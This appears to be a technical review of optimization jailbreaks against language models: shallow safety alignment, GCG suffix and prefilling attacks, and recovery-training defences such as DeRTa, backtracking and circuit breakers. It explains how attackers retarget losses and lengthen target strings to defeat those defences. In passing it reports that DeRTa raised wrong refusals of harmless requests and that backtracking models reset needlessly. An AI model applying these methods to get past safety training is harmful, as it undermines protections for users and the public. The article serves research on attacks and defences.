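# Retargeted optimization jailbreaks against language models trained to recover from harmful prefixes

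## Why safety training fails after the first words, and the two attacks that use this

A jailbreak is a technique for making a safety-trained language model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand and find others by optimization, in which a program searches for an input that makes the model more likely to reply with a chosen text. That text is usually a short opening such as "Sure, here is", because a model that has begun to agree tends to continue. Some developers now train models to return to refusing even after such an opening. Researchers testing those models have responded by changing the optimization's target, and the resulting attacks are retargeted optimization jailbreaks.

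A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each new token therefore depends on all the text before it, including any existing part of the answer, even if someone other than the model wrote it.

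Training on large amounts of text produces a base model, which will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for the ones people prefer. Anyone who has the model's weights has white-box access, meaning they can read its probabilities, compute gradients through it and control every token in its context. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so everyone has this access.

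Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets an answer judged harmful. The judge is nearly always another program.

### Alignment a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call training "shallow safety alignment" when it changes a base model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer. Refusals begin in very similar ways. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's aligned model Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

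Those openings reduce harmful answers even in a model with no refusal training. The base version of the same model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answer was made to start with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. Google's Gemma-7B base model went from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%, depending on the wording. This is not very surprising, since a base model has learned from ordinary writing that text opening with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. But it means that safety training can get most of the measurable safety by making a few opening words likely and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

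Whether real training takes the shortcut is a separate matter, and Qi and colleagues tested it by comparing aligned and base models token by token. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo to write a harmful answer $h$ to each request $x$. Both models then read the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer, and the researchers computed how far apart their predictions for token $k$ were:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

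This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. A few tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted much as the base model would. KL divergence measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so it cannot by itself show whether a model is safe at a given depth. However, a fine-tuning experiment also suggests that safety training mainly affects the opening tokens. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest on those tokens, and six gradient steps raised the ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%.

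The probability of a whole harmful answer factors into the probability of its first token and the probability of the rest given that token:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

In the extreme case, training drives the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives this answer when somebody just asks for it. But if the first token appears for any reason, the rest of the answer is certain to follow. Testers who only send requests and read replies cannot distinguish this model from one that stays safe after the first token.

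Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has started to comply. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't write ones that start to comply and then refuse, because nobody talks like that. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes only answers the model produces itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, a 2026 analysis of these learning dynamics, also attributes the problem to a more general tendency of models to stay consistent with what they have already written, which makes them less likely to change course.

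The original measurements come from models of about seven billion parameters in two families, and Qi and colleagues do not claim that shallow alignment explains every vulnerability. However, in October 2026 *ShallowDefend* still described shallow alignment as the known condition of current models.

### The suffix attack

A suffix attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string that an optimizer chose to make the model comply. The standard version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It requires white-box access to at least one model.

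Take the placeholder request "Tell me how to do X". The attacker adds a suffix $s$ of 20 arbitrary tokens and picks a target string $t$, the text whose probability the attack will try to raise. In GCG this is an affirmative target, one that only agrees to help: "Sure, here is how to do X". The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target, summed over its $H$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, s, t_{<i})$$

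A low loss means that the model is likely to begin its response to the request and suffix with exactly the target string. The loss does not depend on anything the model writes after that string.

Zou and colleagues argued against two other targets. An attacker could optimize for the full text of a harmful answer, but this requires one exact wording when many would do, possibly one to which the model assigns a low probability, and it makes the suffix specific to one request. Optimizing for the first token alone allows unrelated answers, because a suffix instructing the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. Repeating the request inside the target keeps the answer on the subject.

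Minimizing the loss is difficult because tokens are discrete, so a suffix can't be adjusted by small amounts. At each step, GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token choice at each suffix position. This gives a rough linear estimate of the effect of each possible swap, and GCG keeps the 256 most promising replacements per position. It then draws 512 candidate suffixes at random from these, each differing from the current suffix in one token, runs the model on all of them to get their exact losses, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. The original experiments repeated this for 500 steps. AutoPrompt, an older method, works almost the same way but chooses in advance which position to change. Allowing swaps at any position improved results substantially with the same amount of compute.

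GCG's published success rates are now out of date. Attacking one request at a time, GCG succeeded on 99% of harmful behaviours with Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and on 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single universal suffix, optimized over 25 requests at once by adding up their losses and gradients, worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2. Some suffixes optimized on open models also worked on commercial models that the attackers could only query. When a request was counted as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the success rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66.0% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

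Newer models resist the plain attack better, at least when the search is small. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, obtained an ASR of only 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They ran 200 steps with 100 candidates each, well below the original budget, so the result doesn't show what a determined attacker would achieve.

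The optimizer does not depend on the content of the target. In a separate test, Zou and colleagues let the optimized tokens make up the whole prompt and tried to make the model output exact harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average. GCG produced 88% of them from Vicuna-7B and 57% from Llama-2-7B-Chat. An attacker with a different objective can therefore keep the search procedure and replace the loss.

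### What counts as a success

Phrase matching is the judging method that takes the least compute. It counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. This overstates success, sometimes by a lot. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, Tan and colleagues measured an ASR of 93.3% by phrase matching and 62.6% when GPT-4o checked the same kind of output for harmful content. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, ran a short GCG attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and got 76% by phrase matching but 0% from the judge of HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark. Phrase matching gave 39% even for requests with no attack.

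Judges that classify answers by meaning are better, but their verdicts differ from human labels and from one another. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges on 596 human-labeled answers. A purpose-built classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as judges flagged few harmless answers but found between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. Adding one refusal sentence before unchanged harmful text flipped the chat models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. This matters for models trained to recover mid-answer, because their outputs can contain both harmful text and a refusal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also reports that judges become unreliable when an attack changes the kind of output they grade.

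An ASR also depends on the number of attempts, so it means little unless the reader knows both that number and the judge used. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, counted a request as broken if any of 115 attempts produced a harmful answer. By that rule, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, failed on 83% of requests with no attack beyond asking repeatedly.

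### The prefilling attack

A prefilling attack skips the search. The attacker writes the first tokens of the model's answer and lets the model continue. If those tokens are $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k$, the model draws its own first token from

$$p(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k)$$

and goes on from there. When the planted tokens begin a harmful answer they form a harmful prefix, the same term that applies when the model has produced such an opening itself. The attack needs no gradients, only control over where the answer starts, and anyone running an open-weight model has that.

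Some companies have also offered prefilling as a feature. Anthropic's older documentation recommended it for enforcing output formats and skipping preambles. Anthropic has since withdrawn it from newer models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as not supporting prefilling, and such models return an error when a request ends in a partial answer. This prevents prefilling through the interface, but it does not extend the underlying model's alignment any further past the first words of a response.

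Very little prefilled text can jailbreak a shallowly aligned model. When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first tokens of prepared harmful answers, five tokens gave an ASR of 42.1%, ten gave 51.5% and forty gave 57.0%, so the first five tokens had most of the effect.

On recent models, the wording of the prefill matters more. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models and model configurations, using 179 requests that mostly concern weapons of mass destruction. Averaged over six recent large models, a generic "Sure, I can help you with that" succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while an agreement that named the request succeeded on 47.1%. When the attacker could try every kind of prefill, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly all of these models, and it was still 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models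 were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

### Why both attacks stop at the opening

The earlier factorization works at any depth. Split the harmful answer after its first $k$ tokens:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_{\le k} \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

GCG searches for a suffix that raises the first factor, while a prefilling attack sets it to 1. Neither attack has to optimize the second factor against a shallowly aligned model, because refusal training has left that factor close to its value in the base model. Cakar and colleagues state explicitly that GCG relies on the first few tokens to determine the direction of the rest of the answer.

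*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on a different defence, directly tests how far that assumption holds. It prefilled responses with the first 5 to 25 tokens of the affirmative targets that GCG uses on HarmBench, which gives the attacker the opening that the suffix search is meant to produce. The average ASR on ordinary safety-trained models was 49.6%. GCG could exceed this rate, because its suffix stays in the context and may keep influencing the answer after the opening. Still, the result indicates that an affirmative opening alone was enough only about half the time, even without any special defence.

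Training can also lower the second factor directly, for instance with safety recovery examples, in which a refusal follows a harmful prefix. The model can then begin with exactly the words the attacker chose, bringing the standard GCG loss to its minimum, and still end its answer with a refusal.

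## How models are trained to recover from a harmful opening

Recovery training is any training that teaches a model to recover, meaning to return to a refusal after a harmful prefix. Standard refusal training raises $\pi(r \mid x)$, the probability of a refusal $r$ given the request $x$ alone. Recovery training also raises $\pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$, the probability of that refusal after the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$. Because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1, a more likely refusal leaves less probability for the rest of the harmful answer. If the refusal remains likely even for large $k$, the model has what Qi and colleagues call deep safety alignment, meaning its safety behaviour still controls the output many tokens into a harmful answer.

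The simplest way to construct training examples is to join a harmful prefix to a refusal. DeRTa also trains the model specifically on the switch from harmful text to a refusal. Backtracking gives the model a token that deletes what it has written so far.

### Safety recovery examples

Qi and colleagues started from 256 harmful instructions, mostly from an older red-teaming dataset, and checked that none appeared in their test sets. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat to generate a refusal to each instruction, and a copy they had jailbroken by fine-tuning to generate a harmful answer. This gave 256 triplets $(x, h, r)$ of instruction, harmful answer and refusal.

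A safety recovery example cuts the harmful answer after $k$ tokens and puts the refusal directly behind it, even in the middle of a sentence. For the placeholder request "Tell me how to do X", the answer might read "Step 1: Gather the I cannot fulfill your request." The training loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

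The first term makes the refusal more likely after the prefix. It covers only the refusal's tokens, so the model does not learn to write the harmful prefix itself. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The second term penalizes drift from the original model on normal requests, where $x'$ is a harmless instruction and $y'$ is the original model's answer to it. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and put 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones in each batch. Training takes only about 160 updates, or ten passes over the triplets.

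*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* helps explain why so little training can have a large effect. The gradient from a training token shrinks as the model's probability for that token approaches 1. In an ordinary refusal, the words after "I cannot" are easy to predict, so the model learns mostly from the opening. A refusal that interrupts a harmful sentence is unexpected wherever it comes, so it produces a large gradient at that position. The paper's formal result assumes near-certain predictions, but in two Llama base models the measured probabilities of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5. In real training, then, learning is only partly concentrated on the opening.

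After the extra training, the model differed much more from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. Its general usefulness barely changed. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a standard instruction-following test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Meta has not published its alignment data, so Qi and colleagues could only fine-tune a model that was already aligned. They call this suboptimal and would have preferred to include the examples in alignment training from the start.

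### DeRTa: training the switch at every position

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, began by counting where refusals occur, and found that a model that had not refused by its fifth token almost never refused later. Across 800 queries from six attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a refusal word within its first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the counts were 441 and two.

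Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), has a loss with two terms:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})\Big]$$

The first term works like a safety recovery example, except that the random prefix can be as long as the whole harmful answer. The second raises the probability of "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful answer. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore gives DeRTa 200 switches from harm to refusal to train on, while a safety recovery example contains one. Neither term trains the model to produce the harmful tokens.

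Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Mistral base models on 3,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 ordinary ones. For the smaller models, they used a 95% dropout rate on the "sorry" token, so training apparently applied the second term at only about one position in twenty.

An ablation on Llama-3-70B in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* separates the effects of the two terms. Its attacks include CompletingAttack, which removes the markers separating the user's turn from the model's and rewrites the request as text for the model to continue, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in a code-completion task.

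| Training | CompletingAttack ASR | CodeAttack ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Harmful-prefix term only | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| Switch term only | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| Both terms | 4.0% | 21.5% |

The prefix-only scores are identical to those the paper reports for its reimplementation of Qi and colleagues' method, so the table also compares the two kinds of training directly. Training on refusals after harmful prefixes helped a lot against attacks that resembled a prefilled answer but not at all against those that disguised the request, while the switch term helped against both.

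DeRTa also makes models refuse too many harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the 70B model's rate of wrong refusals rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 of those questions to the training data lowered the rate on the rest to 18.0%. The average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks then rose from 8.8% to 13.2%, still far below the 70.6% with ordinary safety training.

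### Backtracking

With safety recovery examples and DeRTa, the user still receives any harmful text that comes before the refusal. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) removed this text by adding a special token, RESET, to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the serving software shows the user only what follows it. The discarded draft stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer reply.

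Training has two stages. The first is supervised, with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{RESET}, r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\big]$$

The researchers chose $k$ by trying random cuts until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, flagged the prefix as unsafe, so that the text before the reset is recognizably harmful. As in the other methods, the loss excludes the prefix.

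Supervised training alone had almost no effect. On 1,033 safety-test prompts, the trained Llama-3-8B discarded its draft and started again in 0.2% of its answers, a figure called the reset rate. It gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of the prompts, compared with 5.3% for a model trained on the same data without backtracking.

The second stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

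$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to that copy. Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of pair, written here with the preferred answer on the left:

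$$(h_{\le k}, \text{RESET}, r) \succ h \qquad\qquad r \succ (r_{\le k}, \text{RESET}, h)$$

One type of preference pair favours resetting over finishing a harmful answer, and the other favours finishing a safe answer over abandoning it for a harmful one. After DPO on these pairs, the reset rate on the same prompts was 49.9%, and unsafe answers fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained with DPO but without backtracking. The reset rate of the smaller Gemma-2-2B rose from 2.4% to 60.6%.

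Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety gain to the higher reset rate, but they do not explain why supervised training produced so few resets. The form of the pairs suggests one reason. In the left-hand pair, both answers begin with the same prefix $h_{\le k}$, so its probability cancels and the loss depends on

$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{RESET}, r \mid x, h_{\le k}) - \log \pi_\theta(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

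DPO raises the probability of a reset and directly lowers the probability of the harmful continuation at the same point in the text. The supervised loss includes only the probability of a reset.

The rejected answer in the right-hand pair contains harmful text after the reset, so no pair penalizes a needless reset from one safe reply to another. Zhang and colleagues considered adding pairs that do, but did not test them. Their Llama model reset on about half the safety prompts, although the comparison model answered only about one in twenty unsafely, so many of the resets were probably unnecessary. On these prompts, resetting delayed the first useful token by about a second and cut throughput by roughly 12%. The model almost never reset on ordinary requests.

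Unlike the other two methods, backtracking relies on the serving software to hide discarded drafts and protect the RESET token. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can study the weights but must attack through an interface that does both. Someone running the weights on their own computer could read the discarded draft or block the model from generating the token.

### Results against standard attacks

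The table below gives attack success rates before and after recovery training for attacks that nobody had retargeted at these defences. For Yuan and colleagues, it reports CompletingAttack in place of an ordinary prefilling attack, which they did not run.

| Training | Model | Attack that supplies the opening | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety recovery examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.1% → 3.4% (20-token prefill) | 65.6% → 19.0% |
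| DeRTa | Llama-3-8B | 93.0% → 6.0% (CompletingAttack) | 32.0% → 2.0% |
| DeRTa | Mistral-7B | 82.5% → 7.5% (CompletingAttack) | 50.0% → 16.0% |
| Backtracking | Llama-3-8B | 85.0% → 2.6% (prefill) | 62.5% → 16.5% |
| Backtracking | Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% → 11.6% (prefill) | 77.0% → 32.0% |

Attacks that supply the opening nearly stop working, except on the small Gemma model. GCG's success rate also falls sharply, but in four of the five rows it is still between a quarter and two fifths of its original value. The exception is DeRTa on Llama-3-8B, where GCG was fairly weak to begin with.

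The three methods can't be ranked from these rows because the studies ran and judged their attacks differently. Qi and colleagues optimized one suffix over 50 harmful behaviours, repeated the search ten times and averaged the three best runs, because GCG sometimes failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues optimized a separate suffix for each request. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, while Yuan and colleagues judged answers by hand. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which had also selected their training examples, so their results may somewhat overstate how well the backtracking models resist attack.

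Recovery extends to prefills longer than the prefixes used in training, but it weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Qi and colleagues trained on prefixes of up to 100 tokens and tested prefills of up to 40, where the attack success rate was only 4.5%. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* retrained the same chat model with every harmful prefix fixed at 50 tokens. Prefills of 25 tokens then succeeded on 3.8% of requests, 50 tokens on 9.0%, 75 tokens on 13.2% and 100 tokens on 20.9%. Without recovery examples, the rates ranged from 75.3% to 84.3%.

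Recovery training does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model had an attack success rate of 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same fine-tuning.

### Why the suffix attack does better than prefilling

It is odd that GCG should be the stronger attack here, since its search can fail and a prefilling attack gets the opening for free. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the suffix does some damage of its own. It usually looks like gibberish, and they suspect that it takes the model outside its training distribution, where its learned recovery is less reliable. Recovery training lowered $\pi(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$ on plain requests, but a suffix attack depends on

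$$\pi(h_{>k} \mid x, s, h_{\le k})$$

and the training data contained no optimized suffix $s$.

The reset rates fit this explanation. After supervised training alone, the backtracking Llama model reset in 66.7% of prefilled answers but in only 4.0% of answers under GCG. Prefilling succeeded on 25.2% of requests and GCG on 60.5%, close to the 65.5% GCG achieved without backtracking. The model had learned to recover from a harmful opening but mostly failed to do so when a suffix was present. Preference training narrowed the gap, raising the reset rates to 98.9% for prefilling and 69.0% for GCG.

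The conjecture that the suffix works by being unfamiliar is still untested, and the suffix might instead push the model towards compliance in some more specific way. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the same prefilled opening with and without a suffix, which would at least have shown how much the suffix adds.

AutoDAN, an attack that evolves long jailbreak prompts from hand-written ones, uses wording that is unfamiliar but readable. It still succeeded on 37.0% of requests against the preference-trained Llama model, although the model reset 84.5% of the time. Only 15.5% of answers had no reset, so at least 21.5% of requests must have produced a harmful answer after the model discarded its first draft. On ordinary prompts, Zhang and colleagues had found that text after a reset was almost always safe.

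### Later versions of recovery training

GCG succeeds much less often against two methods from 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to delete a chosen number of tokens instead of the whole draft. This builds on *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), which argued that discarding pages of output because of one toxic sentence is wasteful. After supervised training on constructed mistakes, the model practises on its own mistakes. It generates answers, and a second language model checks them for violations. A safe answer or a successful correction earns a reward of 1. The penalty is 1 for an uncorrected violation, 0.5 for a needless deletion and 0.2 for a failed correction.

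Sel and colleagues report that GCG succeeded 4.7% of the time on AdvBench, the benchmark from the original GCG paper, compared with 65.6% for the untreated model. This baseline is questionable because they worked with Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, but their four untreated figures for GCG and for an attack on sampling settings are identical to Qi and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. If Sel and colleagues took the baseline from the earlier paper, they compared different models, and the size of the improvement is unknown.

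*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tries to train models on the positions that are hardest to recover from. The method tests a short harmful passage at 32 random points in a refusal, picks the point where the current model is most likely to continue the harm, and trains the model to refuse from there. On 200 HarmBench requests, this cut GCG's success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5% to 2.5%. The paper doesn't report a GCG result for ordinary recovery examples in the same set-up, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing hard positions. Against plain prefilling, the method did no better than training with the fixed 50-token prefixes.

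### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a related defence that also acts after a harmful answer has begun. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models on harmful text, but with a loss on the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes while processing each token. For harmful text $x_s$ the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\ \text{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big)$$

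where the two representations come from the original model and the model in training. Minimizing it makes the new representation point in an unrelated direction, so the model loses the internal state it was using to continue the harmful answer. A second loss keeps representations of harmless text close to the original. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ASR fell from 84.9% to 3.3% for prefilling and from 44.5% to 2.5% for GCG.

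A circuit breaker interrupts harmful generation without teaching the model to write a refusal at that point, and the output often becomes incoherent instead. As with a recovery-trained model, an attack must keep a harmful answer going past its opening. But a model with a circuit breaker has no learned refusal or RESET token for the attack to suppress, so results against circuit breakers apply to recovery training only by analogy.

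## Longer and better-chosen target strings

The GCG loss covers only the target string, so optimizing for an affirmative target does not penalize the model for recovering later. The simplest form of retargeting changes only the target string and keeps the same optimizer and loss. Attackers use a longer target or choose one based on what the model tends to write after it.

### Reversal after a forced opening

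Models were already refusing after a forced affirmative opening before anyone tested recovery training against suffix attacks. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) attacked Llama-2 and Phi-3 with affirmative targets and found that both models often "reversed" after writing the forced opening, so an attack could fail even with a loss near zero. In their example, the answer opens by agreeing and restating the request, as the target required, but the same sentence then warns that the act is illegal and harmful, and the next one begins "I cannot".

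Part of the explanation is that many of the optimizer's suffixes contained a piece of the target string, which the model repeated. This copying lowers the loss quickly, but the suffix has no effect once the copying is finished. That would explain why Thompson and Sklar found that Llama-2 was particularly likely to reverse after such suffixes.

Other suffixes affect more of the response than the opening they were optimized to produce. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports a test of 1,200 suffixes that GCG optimized on Gemma-2-2B, each against a single request. When added to a request whose answer was already prefilled, most of them made the prefilling attack more effective than random suffixes did, so they must have influenced what came after the opening. The result also counts against the idea that suffixes defeat recovery only by being unfamiliar, since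 random suffixes are unfamiliar too. But the Gemma model had no added recovery training, so the test shows only that a suffix can weaken later refusals without being optimized to do so.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) found in *AdvPrefix* that attacks usually fail even when they reach a low loss. They ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labeled the answers by hand. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and off-task answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Prefilling the affirmative target removed the direct refusals but did not raise the success rate much.

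Only some of these failures are recoveries. The "incomplete" answers include some that stop right after the target and others that give the target and then decline. Off-task answers continue past the target but give nothing harmful, for instance by treating the request as a joke or a question about a video game. Almost all of Gemma-2's failures were of these two kinds, and it rarely refused outright, while Llama-2 never gave an incomplete answer.

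### How long a harmful answer has to survive

Suppose that a model partway through a harmful answer starts to recover with probability $q$ at each token. The answer then survives $n$ tokens with probability

$$S(n) = (1-q)^n$$

| Recovery rate per token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

If the model has a 0.02 chance of switching to a refusal at each token, it will usually get through an affirmative opening but almost never finish a full answer. An attack that lowers this chance to 0.001 barely changes how often the model gets through the first ten tokens, but it lets the model finish about three quarters of 300-token answers.

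The calculation assumes a constant rate and an independent chance to recover at each token, but real models don't behave like this. Yuan and colleagues found almost all refusals within the first five tokens in ordinary Llama-3 models, and the recovery-trained Llama-2 model in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* recovered less reliably after longer prefills. If the rate $q_i$ differs at each position, the survival probability is the product of $(1-q_i)$ over all positions, and a few positions with high rates can matter more than all the others.

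The same quantities show what a target string asks of the optimizer. At each position, the model must avoid starting a recovery and must also choose the exact token in the target. If $w_i$ is the probability of that token given that no recovery starts there, the loss splits into two sums:

$$-\log p(t \mid x, s) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} -\log(1-q_i) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{H} -\log w_i$$

The left-hand sum penalizes recovery, and the right-hand sum penalizes departures from the target's wording. With a recovery rate of $q = 0.02$ at each position, the recovery term for a ten-token target is only 0.2, so the loss can be close to zero while the model remains very likely to recover later. For a 100-token target the term is 2.0, and the optimizer can reduce it by lowering the recovery rate at 90 more positions.

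A long target may also make the model less likely to recover after the target ends, because evidence from long prefills suggests that recovery becomes less likely when more harmful text is already in the context.

### What a longer target costs

The wording loss also grows with length, usually much faster. If the model gives each target token a probability of one half when it isn't recovering, 100 tokens have a wording loss of 69, compared with a recovery loss of 2. A search that keeps the suffix with the lowest total loss will then mostly reduce the wording loss, which doesn't matter to the attacker.

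Text from another source makes this worse because it contains words the model would rarely choose. Thompson and Sklar report that, for one harmful request, the probability that Llama-3-8B's response began with "Here" was $4 \times 10^{-6}$, while the probability for "Sure" was $8 \times 10^{-15}$. Starting the target with "Sure" instead of "Here" therefore adds 20 to the starting loss. Preventing recovery over 300 tokens, with a 0.02 chance of recovery at each token, would add only about 6.

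To save effort on tokens that are already likely, Thompson and Sklar clamp each token's loss so that it stops falling once the token's probability reaches 0.6. This is awkward when the model can recover, because a token with probability 0.98 can still leave a 0.02 chance of recovery at that position, and the clamped loss doesn't reward reducing that chance. Their main way to avoid forcing exact words was to match the predictions of a copy of the model fine-tuned to comply.

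A short suffix may also be unable to control a long target. Few published ablations vary target length, and the clearest one concerns exact strings, not useful answers. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), which describes attacks on models through their interfaces, reports that a 20-token prompt made GPT-3.5 Turbo output 97.9% of harmful target strings of 20 tokens or fewer, but that the success rate fell sharply as targets approached and exceeded the prompt's length. Proportionally longer prompts restored the success rate to 100%, at an average cost of $0.41 per target.

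The paper's two possible explanations are that a short prompt has too few degrees of freedom to encode a long string, and that the search starts badly because the prompt has no room for even one copy of the target. If copying accounts for much of the effect, the result has little bearing on jailbreaks, because Llama-2 was most likely to reverse copied openings. *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks* (2026), which optimizes text inside a tool's description so that an AI agent calls the attacker's chosen function, also found that shorter adversarial strings worked less well. It attributes this partly to its targets being longer than those in ordinary jailbreaks.

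Lengthening the suffix does not reliably solve the problem, because the search has more positions to optimize. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) used random search to make Gemma-7B begin with "Sure" and got the best results with 25 suffix tokens. Longer suffixes gave worse losses on average, and very long ones often made the model answer an unrelated request. The attack success rate was lowest with 60 tokens, although the loss at that length was not the worst. By contrast, *LARGO* (2025), which uses a different optimizer, increased its success rate on Llama-2-7B from 13.0% with 50 suffix tokens to 65.0% with 300. The useful length therefore seems to depend on the optimizer and the model.

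No experiment has varied the length of a harmful target against a recovery-trained model and counted complete harmful answers, so the trade-off between covering more positions and forcing more words is mostly theoretical. An attacker can also avoid fixing the length in advance, as Zhang and colleagues did with a target that grows during their attack on backtracking.

### AdvPrefix: choosing targets by what follows them

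Ideally, an attack would maximize the total probability of every harmful answer that satisfies the request, but there are far too many such answers to compute that sum. An attack with an affirmative target instead maximizes the probability of all answers that start with one phrase, including those that go on to refuse. Zhu and colleagues kept this form of objective but looked for opening phrases that refusals rarely follow.

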